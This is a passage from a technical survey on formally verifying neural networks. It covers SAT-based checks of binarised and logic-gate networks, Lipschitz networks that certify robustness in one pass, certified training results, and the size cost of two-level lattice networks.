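One change was to spread the zero weights more evenly across the layers. Zero weights shorten the counts, but the usual way of producing them left few in the convolutional layers. These layers apply the same weights at every position in the image, so each non-zero weight appears in many constraints. In a small network for MNIST digits, only 16% of the first layer's weights were zero, compared with 81% overall. Jia and Rinard trained a separate on/off mask for each weight, which raised the share to 91% in the first layer and 84% overall. Mean solving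 time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 97.4%.

Another change was to penalise large counts during training. The solver can settle "at most 3 of 200 terms are true" as soon as it knows four true terms, but "at most 100 of 200" may take 101. For a larger convolutional network, the effect was:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, δ = 0.3: mean solving time | 2,443 s | 0.005 s |
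| MNIST: accuracy | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, δ = 8/255: mean solving time | 206 s | 0.009 s |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 53.9% | 35.2% |

The solver had a one-hour limit per image, so the times without a penalty are underestimates. On CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty gave 40.8% accuracy and a solving time of 0.010 seconds. The strongest penalty was almost no faster and lowered accuracy by another five or six points.

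Training for robustness was also difficult, because the output of a binarised unit jumps from −1 to +1 and is flat everywhere else. Training and the usual searches for counterexamples follow a gradient, so they need an artificial slope in place of the real one. With the standard choice of slope, a search found no counterexample for 22.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but exact verification showed that only 11.1% were robust. Jia and Rinard adapted the slope during training and added counterexamples from their solver, which raised the exact figure to 22.6%, compared with 26.4% from the search. Gradient-based testing can therefore badly overstate the robustness of a binarised network, which makes an exact check more valuable.

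### The measured speedup and its price

Jia and Rinard compared their results with published ones for real-valued networks of the same architectures. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust. These are the results for the larger architecture:

| Task | Seconds per image, binarised | Seconds per image, real-valued | Certified accuracy, binarised | Certified accuracy, real-valued |
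|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, δ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 157 | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, δ = 0.3 | 0.12 | 204 | 77.6% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, δ = 2/255 | 0.18 | 366 | 30.5% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, δ = 8/255 | 0.18 | 422 | 22.6% | 19.8% |

Across both architectures, the speedup ranged from 338 to 2,441 times. The real-valued times come from an earlier paper by Xiao and colleagues, so the two sets of runs may have used different hardware. The real-valued verifier also spent much of its time setting up the constraints, which usually means bounding the hidden units separately for each image. On MNIST with δ = 0.1, setup took 156.7 of the 157 seconds, and the search alone was about 109 times faster for the binarised network. Today's general-purpose tools compute such bounds on a GPU, so the total speedup over a 2026 baseline would probably be much smaller.

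Jia and Rinard call the certified accuracy of binarised and real-valued networks comparable in most cases, which seems generous. The binarised networks score higher in two rows of the table, but in both rows the real-valued verifier timed out on some images (24.1% for MNIST and 5.4% for CIFAR-10). If all of those images were robust, the real-valued networks would reach 83.7% and 25.2% and score higher in every row. With the smaller architecture, the binarised networks scored lower on all four tasks, with the largest gap on CIFAR-10 with δ = 2/255 (26.1% against 45.9%).

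Real-valued networks have also improved since 2020. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers that Kaulen trained for VNN-COMP 2026 reach certified accuracies of 66.0% at δ = 2/255 and 35.5% at δ = 8/255. Their architectures differ from those of 2020, so binary weights account for only part of the gap in certified accuracy. The gap still matters to someone choosing a network today, unless newer binarised networks have closed it.

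The SAT form makes complicated requirements easy to state. Jia and Rinard combined two MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image when they disagree, so a successful attack must make both networks choose the same wrong class. This condition combines "and" and "or" across both networks. Their solver took 0.003 seconds per image on average. Attacks succeeded on 17.2% of images, compared with 22.4% for the better network alone.

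### Networks built from logic gates

Binarised units can have hundreds of inputs, and most of the difficulty in verifying them comes from counting those inputs. A logic-gate network avoids this by giving every unit exactly two inputs. Each unit computes one of the 16 logical functions of two true/false values, such as "and" or "exactly one is true".

The connections between units are random and stay fixed. During training, each unit outputs a weighted mixture of all 16 two-input Boolean functions, so that gradient methods can adjust the weights. After training, each unit keeps a single function, which leaves a logic circuit that a chip can run directly, without multiplication.

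Such a circuit translates easily into clauses. The gate "y = a and b" takes three:

(not y or a) and (not y or b) and (y or not a or not b)

A two-input gate needs at most four clauses in a SAT encoding, because its truth table has only four rows. Counting is needed only at the output, where each class has a block of bits and the circuit predicts the class with the most true bits.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used this to check global requirements. One was fairness, which requires the network to put two people in the same class if they differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity and the network is sufficiently confident about one of them. Confidence is the winning class's share of all true output bits. The requirement compares two runs of the network, so the formula contains two copies of the circuit.

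The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, so encoding both copies of even the largest takes at most 7,200 clauses, not including the clauses for the final count. Kresse and colleagues trained the networks on five datasets about credit, income, law school and criminal justice, with 7 to 16 features per person, and describe the networks' accuracy as competitive.

For one of the largest networks, on the criminal justice data, each fairness check took less than 10 seconds. Kresse and colleagues also searched for the lowest confidence level above which each network is fair, with a limit of eight hours. The search succeeded for every network except those with more than 100 gates per layer for the German credit data, which has the most features (16). On the other datasets, it succeeded even for networks with three times as many gates, so the number of gates is a poor guide to difficulty.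 Kresse and colleagues suspect that the number of classes also matters, because checks were generally faster with more classes.

They also confirmed that at least one input reaches each confidence level they found. Without this check, a fairness result could be meaningless, because a network that is never 90% confident automatically meets any requirement about inputs on which it is 90% confident.

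Truth-table networks apply the same idea to slightly larger units. Each unit has only a few binary inputs, so after training a program can tabulate its output for every combination, however complicated the calculation inside. Six inputs give a table of 64 rows, while 100 would give about 10³⁰. According to Kresse and colleagues, Benamira and colleagues (2024) verified relatives of logic-gate networks, but only for local robustness.

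The evidence for verifying logic-gate networks is promising but narrow. In the fairness experiments, a standard SAT solver often took only seconds to decide whether a network met a requirement covering every pair of possible inputs, which a general-purpose verifier would struggle to do. But these networks had at most 900 gates and classified short rows of data. Researchers have trained larger logic-gate networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the experiments don't show how well verification would scale to those.

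### General-purpose tools on binarised networks

Binarised units are a poor match for the linear bounds that most general-purpose verifiers use. If the value entering a ReLU unit lies between −0.1 and 0.1, two parallel lines can enclose the output with a gap of 0.05, and the gap shrinks as the range narrows. The output of a binarised unit jumps from −1 to +1 at its threshold, so any lines above and below it are at least 2 apart there, however narrow the range around the threshold. Cutting the input set into smaller pieces therefore helps only once the pieces are small enough to keep the unit's input on one side of the threshold.

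VNN-COMP tests this with a traffic-sign benchmark. Its three networks sort photographs of German road signs into 43 classes:

| Image size | Binary parameters | Real-valued parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 95.3% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.5% |

The real-valued parameters belong to batch normalisation. The network without them is far less accurate, although it also works with smaller images.

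The requirements cover local robustness for three images per network, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. That makes 45 instances, each with a time limit of 480 seconds. In 2026, no tool proved robustness for any instance. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. The other tools scored nothing, including NeuralSAT and NNV, whose teams had entered every benchmark in the regular track.

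At least 36 of the requirements are false, so at most nine could be proved, and those nine may be false as well. The results therefore do not show that general-purpose tools are unable to prove requirements on binarised networks. A counterexample for a small change also counts for every larger one, so the undecided requirements are probably those with the smallest distances. There are nine combinations of network and image, so the nine undecided requirements could be the ones that allow changes of up to 1, one for each combination.

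The results show that counterexamples are much harder to find on this benchmark than on ordinary networks. PyRAT found almost as many as α,β-CROWN across the regular track, but here it found one and α,β-CROWN found 36. A likely reason is that many searches depend on gradients, and binarised units have flat slopes.

No SAT-based tool for binarised networks took part, so the benchmark cannot show whether one would do better. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* lists four entrants for the traffic sign benchmark, all general-purpose tools. A specialised solver might well struggle too. The traffic sign networks have far more parameters than the MNIST network on which MiniSatCS needed 756 seconds per image before the change in training, and their designers chose the architectures for accuracy rather than ease of verification. A fair test would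 be to run MiniSatCS or a similar solver on the nine open instances, and then on networks of the same size trained with sparse weights and small counts.

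## Networks that certify robustness in one forward pass

SAT solvers, region searches and branch and bound all search for a violation, which can take a long time. A designer can avoid the search by building the network to limit how much its outputs can change when the input changes. A single forward pass then gives a distance the input can move without changing the predicted class. This check takes about as long as the prediction, so a system can run it on every input during use. However, the method covers little beyond local robustness, and it fails to certify some inputs at which the network is robust.

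### From a margin to a radius

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

distance from f(x) to f(x′) ≤ L × distance from x to x′

For a function of one variable, L limits how steep the graph can be. L depends on the distance measure. Robustness papers mostly use Euclidean or ℓ∞ distance, where ℓ∞ is the largest change in any single input. The local robustness requirements in earlier sections use ℓ∞.

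Let m be the margin, meaning the highest class score minus the second highest. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance δ, the scores together move by at most Lδ. The margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. Each then changes by Lδ/√2, so the margin shrinks by √2Lδ. The predicted class therefore cannot change while

δ < m / (√2 L)

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.42. For ℓ∞ distance, every score can move by the full Lδ, so the margin can shrink by 2Lδ. The radius is then m/(2L), or 0.30 in the same example.

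The result is a radius, so one run shows which values of δ are certified. A verifier that takes δ as an input and returns yes or no would need a binary search to find a radius. The radius measures only how stable the prediction is, so a wrong prediction can have as large a radius as a correct one.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless L is small. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of Euclidean size about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. The other network, with L = 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24.

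### Why an ordinary network does not qualify

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a ReLU network's layers gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The ReLU step has constant 1, and a linear layer's Euclidean constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. The bound is often far above the true constant because the layers rarely all stretch the same direction the most.

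The absolute value function shows the problem. As a ReLU network it is

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Its graph has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, so the true constant is 1. But each of the two linear layers has a Euclidean constant of √2, so their product is 2, which halves every radius. In *ExLipBaB* (2026), most ReLU networks trained on this function had a true constant very close to 1, but the product of the layers' constants was almost 200% too high on average, which would cut the radius to about a third.

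A user could instead compute the exact Lipschitz constant, as ExLipBaB does for piecewise linear networks. This takes only one search per network. But ordinary training doesn't keep the constant small, so even the exact value may give tiny certified radii.

Designers therefore limit each layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 and train for large margins. Scaling up the outputs multiplies L and the margin by the same factor, so it does not help. A typical training loss penalises any image whose correct class leads by less than √2Lδ, where δ is the target radius.

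### Layers that preserve length

For Euclidean distance, the simplest way to limit a layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 is to divide its weight matrix by the largest singular value. But the layer then shrinks vectors in most directions, and over many layers this shrinks the margins too. An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation or reflection, has constant 1 without this loss because it keeps the length of every vector unchanged.

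An ordinary training step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by where the constraint enters:

- In the loss: a penalty grows as the matrix departs from orthogonality. The result is close to orthogonal, but not guaranteed to be.
- In the network: a formula turns unrestricted parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix. One example is (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with A = θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for every θ. After training, a program can compute the matrix once and store it.
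- In the optimiser: each training step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of leaving it.

Whichever remedy the designer chooses, the check computes the margin and divides it by √2L.

Convolutions are harder to constrain because the same weights apply at every position, and many methods need a Fourier transform in each layer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced convolutions with a step that shifts some image channels by one pixel. The shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves length. They trained networks of up to two billion parameters this way, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

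The method does not work for standard transformers. An attention layer applies weights that depend on its input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast and it has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Sorting instead of ReLU

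A ReLU network cannot represent the absolute value function if every linear layer has Lipschitz constant 1. To keep a slope of 1 or −1, the network must pass on the full change in x at every point. A ReLU unit passes on nothing when it is off, so every unit that carries part of the change would always have to be on. The network would then be linear, so it could not represent |x|.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed a replacement activation function called GroupSort in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018). It divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each. With groups of two, each pair (a, b) becomes max(a, b) and min(a, b). Sorting only rearranges values, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for both Euclidean and ℓ∞ distance. A network can compute |x| by computing x and −x, sorting them, and outputting the larger, with an ℓ∞ constant of 1 in each layer. If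 both linear layers instead use weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, the network still computes |x|, and each layer has a Euclidean constant of 1.

Norm-limited GroupSort networks can provably approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant. The proof uses the fact that the maximum or minimum of several functions is never steeper than the steepest of them. For the same reason, a TLL network can also certify robustness in one forward pass if its steepest local linear function is known.

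The theorem constrains the weights in a way that suits ℓ∞ distance, and Brau and colleagues note that it does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance. Such results also cover only networks with one output, while a classifier usually has many. Network size is another limitation. According to *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020), known ReLU constructions need fewer units to reach high precision when there are several inputs, although they don't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant.

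The weakness of ReLU also depends on how the designer divides the network into layers. In a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input, one unit is enough:

x + 2 max(0, −x) = |x|

Bounding the two terms separately gives a Lipschitz constant of 3, but the layer as a whole has a constant of 1. Some designs build every layer in this form. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function that has the same constant.

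### Networks for ℓ∞ distance

The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a linear unit is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If that sum is at most 1 and there are d inputs, at least one input has a weight of no more than 1/d. When each input is 0 or 1, the function max(x₁, …, x_d) computes their logical "or", and it rises by 1 when any single input goes from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0. The linear unit rises by at most 1/d for at least one of those inputs.

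*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this limit holds at any depth for networks that combine norm-limited linear layers with functions applied to one unit at a time. For "or", "and" and every other non-constant function of how many of the d inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which these networks can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d). A better classifier with the same Lipschitz constant could reach 1/2. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 1/(2d) is about 0.0006, while robustness tests on MNIST usually allow changes of 0.1 or 0.3.

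An ℓ∞-distance network avoids weighted sums. Each unit stores a point w and computes

maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If each input changes by at most δ, so does each difference |xᵢ − wᵢ|, and so does the largest of them. The unit's Lipschitz constant is therefore 1 whatever its weights are, so training needs no constraint. The check just halves the margin. For inputs between 0 and 1, setting every wᵢ to −1 and b to −1 gives max(x₁, …, x_d), the function that linear units handle badly. Zhang and colleagues proved that two layers of these units can represent every logical function, whereas GroupSort with groups of two needs a depth proportional to d for some of them.

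Only the input with the largest difference affects an ℓ∞-distance unit's output, which makes the unit hard to train with gradients. Zhang and colleagues' SortNet sorts the differences and takes a weighted sum with geometrically shrinking weights. With a shrinking factor of zero, the sum reduces to the ℓ∞-distance unit's output. During training, a random estimate replaces the sorting, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of an ordinary network.

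### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising any input never lowers the output. A verifier can find its exact output range on a box by running it only twice, at the corner l where every input is lowest and the corner u where every input is highest. Going from l to any point x in the box, or from x to u, never requires lowering an input, so f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). Both corners belong to the box, so these bounds are exact. The check is sound and complete for box properties, with any number of inputs.

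The output may fall as some inputs rise. For example, if a braking command rises with speed and falls with distance to the obstacle, it is largest at the highest speed and the shortest distance.

A ReLU network is guaranteed to be monotonic if it has no negative weights after the input. Interval bounds are exact on such a network because W⁻ is zero, so the lower bound W⁺l + W⁻u + b reduces to the ordinary calculation at l. However, these networks can only bend upwards, so they cannot represent min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off.

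A TLL network has no such restriction. It is monotone if none of its local linear functions slopes downwards, and every monotone piecewise linear function can be written as a TLL formula of this kind, using its own linear pieces. For these networks, finding a lower limit on a box takes one run instead of a search through the regions. This does not contradict the hardness result for lower limits, because the 3SAT encoding needs both ½ − x and x − ½, which slope in opposite directions.

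The two-corner check is weaker outside this setting. The difference between two monotone outputs may not be monotone, so the corners only give a separate range for each output. If the input set is a polytope, the corners of the surrounding box may lie outside it, and a violation at such a corner does not prove that there is one inside the polytope.

The task must also be monotone. Ladner and colleagues describe database networks that estimate how many results a query will return and must give larger estimates for larger inputs. A monotone architecture meets this requirement without any check. Ordinary training does not guarantee monotonicity, as the monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu networks showed.

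### What interval bounds cannot prove

Interval bounds are too wide for the earlier example, x − max(0, 2x − 2), even where the ReLU unit is always on. If x varies by ±δ around 2, the output also varies by ±δ, but interval bounds give ±3δ.

Different weights can sometimes compute the same function with a smaller loss. But Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that the problem is partly inherent. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, for some simple datasets, interval bounds cannot certify enough robustness for any standard ReLU network. The theorem covers only interval bounds, so linear bounds or branch and bound may still succeed.

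### What a Lipschitz certificate leaves open

The certificate assumes that the margin shrinks at the fastest rate L allows. If the margin shrinks at a tenth of that rate around some input, the certified radius is ten times too small. An input with a certified radius below δ is therefore "unknown", not "violated". A user can pass such inputs to a general-purpose verifier if it supports the network's layers.

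The radius also suits only one measure of distance. If each of d inputs changes by δ, the Euclidean distance is δ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so √d is about 55. A Euclidean radius of 0.42 therefore guarantees robustness only when every input changes by up to about 0.0076, just under 2/255.

Proving other requirements takes extra work. Suppose a network with five inputs between 0 and 1 has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1, and its output stays at least 0.05 below a limit. A user can divide the input set into cells of width 0.1, run the network at the centre of each cell, and add 0.05 to each result. This proves that the output never exceeds the limit and takes 100,000 runs, which is practical. With ten inputs, it would take ten billion runs.

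The guarantee also depends on a correct value of L. A common method for estimating each layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too low and the radius too large. An estimate 1% too low in each of 32 layers would inflate the radius by about 38%. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above.

Rounding and programming errors can have similar effects. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference program for GloRo, an early system of this type. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, although attacks produced many counterexamples within that distance. Hu and colleagues train in 16-bit arithmetic and correct small departures from orthogonality once per epoch. A careful user would recompute an upper limit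 on L from the final weights of any such network.

### Training ordinary networks for verification

The alternative is to keep a standard ReLU network and train it so that general-purpose tools can verify it. Adversarial training, which searches for a damaging change to each training image and trains the network on the result, is not enough. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255. Its accuracy was 88.2% on unaltered images and 73.3% under a strong attack, but a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

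Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. The simplest version computes interval bounds on the score differences and penalises the worst case they allow. Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, yet training with them produces better networks than training with tighter bounds, apparently because the loss changes more smoothly with the weights. The drawback is lower standard accuracy. The best published figure for this method on the same task is about 68%.

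MTL-IBP mixes the two losses:

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from interval bounds

Even a small weight on the second term can have a large effect. De Palma used α = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, uses a related mixture and also trains the network to imitate the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained one. At 2/255, this raised standard accuracy from 79.5% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.6%.

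### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Published results allow a direct comparison between SortNet and MTL-IBP networks for ℓ∞ distance. De Palma describes SortNet, from 2022, as the best-performing Lipschitz network for this distance. Kaulen checked the six MTL-IBP networks with α,β-CROWN for VNN-COMP 2026, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Task | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
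|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | None |
| | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | Not given |
| | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | MTL-IBP, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | None |
| | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% | Not given |
| | MTL-IBP | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | MTL-IBP, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SortNet | 25.69% | 18.18% | None |
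| | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% | Not given |
| | MTL-IBP | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | MTL-IBP, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At the small distances, the ordinary networks are clearly better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard-width MTL-IBP network leads SortNet by 9 points in certified accuracy and 16 in standard accuracy. But at 8/255, SortNet is almost 5 points ahead in certified accuracy. Timeouts can't explain that lead, because the MTL-IBP network would reach only 36.8% even if every undecided image were robust. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this distance.

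Timeouts do matter for the wide network at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is lower than the narrower network's, but it could be as high as 74.6% if all the undecided images were robust. The wide network may therefore be more robust than the verifier could prove in time. De Palma also notes that researchers in this field commonly tune settings on the evaluation images, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

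Certifying SortNet takes about as long as measuring its standard accuracy. Verifying the other networks takes much longer. De Palma estimates that verifying CC-Dist on the CIFAR-10 test set takes about 11 seconds per image at 2/255 and 1 second at 8/255. For Kaulen's narrower network at 2/255, the 658 timeouts alone took more than seven days of computing.

For Euclidean distance, Hu and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10:

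| Network | Generated training images | Standard accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

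The last row used a larger network as well as more data, so the generated images alone do not explain the gain. More data helps Lipschitz networks in general. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the largest LipNeXt model reaches 57.0% standard and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. A separate model trained for a distance of 1 reaches 41.0% standard and 22.4% certified accuracy.

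When robustness is measured in Euclidean distance, the main alternative to these networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It works with any network, but it can need around 100,000 runs per image, and its guarantee is only probabilistic. Many general-purpose verifiers are at a disadvantage because they start from a box of inputs. In the CIFAR-10 input space, the corners of the smallest box around a Euclidean ball are about 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so a network must be far more robust than required for a proof over the whole box to succeed.

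## Measuring what the restricted architecture costs

SortNet's lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is part of the price of its fast check, but an accuracy figure doesn't explain where the loss comes from. A restricted architecture can fall short of an ordinary ReLU network in three ways, and each has its own test:

| Loss | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Representation gap | No choice of weights gives the required function | Look for data points that no network of this kind can fit |
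| Size penalty | Suitable weights exist, but only in a much larger network | Count the distinct linear functions in an ordinary network that does the task |
| Training gap | A network of reasonable size could do the task, but training does not find the weights | Train on data from a restricted network with known weights |

Two data points can be enough to show that a restricted architecture cannot represent a function. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot fit two points whose outputs differ by more than the distance between their inputs. A monotone network cannot fit a pair where every input rises and the output falls. Depth can matter too, since a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent max(0, x, y). With a second hidden layer, it can represent the maximum of up to nine inputs, according to a bound in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026).

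### TLL networks have no representation gap

By Tarela and Martínez's theorem, every continuous piecewise linear function f has a TLL formula. If f is built from N distinct linear functions, a simple recipe gives the selector sets:

1. Divide the input set into regions on which the order of the N functions does not change. On each region, f equals a single one of them.
2. For each region, collect every function that is at least as large as f there. This collection is a selector set.

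For the earlier example, with ℓ₁ = x, ℓ₂ = 2 − x and ℓ₃ = x − 2, the recipe gives:

| Region | f equals | Functions at least as large | Their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ | min(x, 2 − x) |
| 1 to 2 | 2 − x | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ | min(x, 2 − x) |
| 2 to 3 | x − 2 | ℓ₁, ℓ₃ | x − 2 |

The maximum of the last column is the original function.

Each minimum equals f on its own region by construction, and the recipe works because no minimum exceeds f anywhere else. To see why, take a point p in the region and any other point q, and draw the chord between the values of f at p and q. If f leaves p along the chord or below it, the linear function at p is at most f(q) at q. If f leaves above the chord, it must return to the chord because f is continuous. The linear function that f follows as it first returns is at least f(p) at p and at most f(q) at q. In both cases, some function in the collection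 for p's region is at most f(q) at q, so the minimum is too.

*Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) and *Lattice theory and algebraic models for deep convolutional learning* (2026) also conclude that every ReLU network has a form of this kind. None of these results limits how large N and M must be.

### Ten tent maps

The tent map rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

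T(x) = min(2x, 2 − 2x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½), for x between 0 and 1

The tent map T takes two ReLU units. Applying T to its own output doubles the number of peaks, because T covers the range from 0 to 1 twice, once rising and once falling. Ten tent maps in a row take 20 units and give a graph with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces, each with slope 1,024 or −1,024.

No two pieces lie on the same line, so a TLL network for this function needs at least 1,024 local linear functions. It also needs at least 512 selector sets, one for each peak. Each selector set takes the minimum of some of the linear functions, and such a minimum never dips between two points of equal height. If it reached 1 at two peaks, it would stay at 1 or above between them, where the true function falls to 0. The deep network has 61 weights and constants, while the TLL network needs 2,048 numbers for its linear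 functions alone.

The penalty can grow with the number of inputs. Applying one copy of this network to x and another to y, then adding √2 times the second output to the first, gives a network with 40 ReLU units and 1,048,576 distinct linear functions.

A general-purpose verifier can prove that the original 20-unit network's output stays between 0 and 1 without splitting anything. This works because, with slope α = ½, the linear bounds on a single tent are exactly 0 and 1, which is also the input range of the next tent.

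A user can test a real network for this problem by sampling many inputs and computing its gradient and constant term at each. The number of distinct pairs is a lower bound on the N of an exact TLL copy. For the ten tent maps, 10,000 random inputs will usually cover all 1,024 pairs. If the count keeps rising as the user adds samples, an exact copy is probably too large to be useful.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* points out that a TLL network stores each linear function once, however many separate regions use it, so it makes sense for the user to count functions rather than regions. A controller that gives the same constant command in a hundred regions needs only one function for all of them.

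### When the extra size cancels the speedup

The number of regions in a lower-limit check grows roughly like Nⁿ/n!. The limits for the tent-map value of N are far above those for the largest networks in the Fast BATLLNN comparison:

| Inputs | N = 64 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1,025 |
| 2 | 2,081 | 524,801 |
| 3 | 43,745 | 179 million |
| 5 | 8.3 million | 9 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10²³ |

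With one input, 1,025 regions are no obstacle. With five, a complete search is out of reach.

A break-even point follows from the same formula. Suppose that a specialised verifier is 400 times faster than a general one on some TLL network, but the real task needs a TLL network with g times as many local linear functions. If the running time is proportional to the number of regions, it grows by gⁿ. The full worst-case bound, with M growing alongside N, gives at least gⁿ⁺⁴. If the general verifier's time stays the same, these values of g cancel the speedup:

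| Inputs | Counting regions only | Full worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The middle column is probably more realistic for two inputs, where measured times grew in proportion to the number of regions. With ten inputs, the two columns hardly differ, and doubling N is enough to cancel a 400-fold advantage.

Upper limits are much less sensitive, because the computation needed to check them has no exponent that grows with n. For the ten tent maps, checking an upper limit takes 512 linear programs, each with two local linear functions.

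Ferlez and colleagues judged from Fast BATLLNN's speed that the trade is "very likely worth the cost", but their paper did not study how to convert deep networks or how much larger the converted networks would be. Their judgement seems plausible for two or three inputs and a modest N, but it is much less convincing for lower limits with ten inputs.

### Converting an existing network

Later work has done more to explain the lattice form than to make conversion practical. *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026) includes lattice-based forms among the representations that can grow exponentially. The conversion it describes first lists the network's regions and the linear function on each. With m regions, it then solves m² linear programs to determine which functions lie above which others. For the ten tent maps, that is about a million linear programs, and the list of regions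 already contains most of the information a verifier needs.

Training a TLL network to imitate the ordinary one, with a small error, is often more realistic. Any proof then applies only to the copy, so the simplest course is to deploy the copy. To keep the original, the developer would have to prove that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than some ε, and then tighten every output limit by ε. Fast BATLLNN cannot check that difference because the original is not a TLL network.

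### Choosing N for a control task

A designer who starts from a control problem can try to calculate a sufficient N before training. Ferlez's AReN algorithm does this for model predictive control, which chooses each command by optimising a plan over several time steps. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the resulting controller is piecewise linear. Each piece corresponds to a set of constraints that limit the best plan, so ρ constraints allow at most 2^ρ pieces. With one command, one measured output and a horizon of five steps, ρ is 22 and the limit is 4.2 million pieces.

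AReN rules out many of these combinations with a SAT solver and linear programs. Its estimates were about a tenth of 2^ρ, and one estimate of more than 300,000 pieces took less than an hour and a half to compute. The architecture can represent the controller in that case, but the system had 100 state variables, so Nⁿ/n! is about 10³⁹⁰, which makes a complete lower-limit check infeasible.

AReN's bound on M also contains a mistake. It should count the regions created by N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, one for each pair of linear functions, but the printed theorem uses N hyperplanes. For example, four linear functions of one input can cross at six points, which gives seven different orders, but the printed formula allows for only five. A designer who wants the guarantee should use the number of pairs in the region formula.

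For nonlinear systems, Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020), in *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, assume that some controller meets the specification with a margin to spare and has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. They lay a grid over the states and count the linear functions needed to interpolate between grid cells. A finer grid follows any such controller more closely. For one output, n states, a state set of width w and grid spacing η, they require

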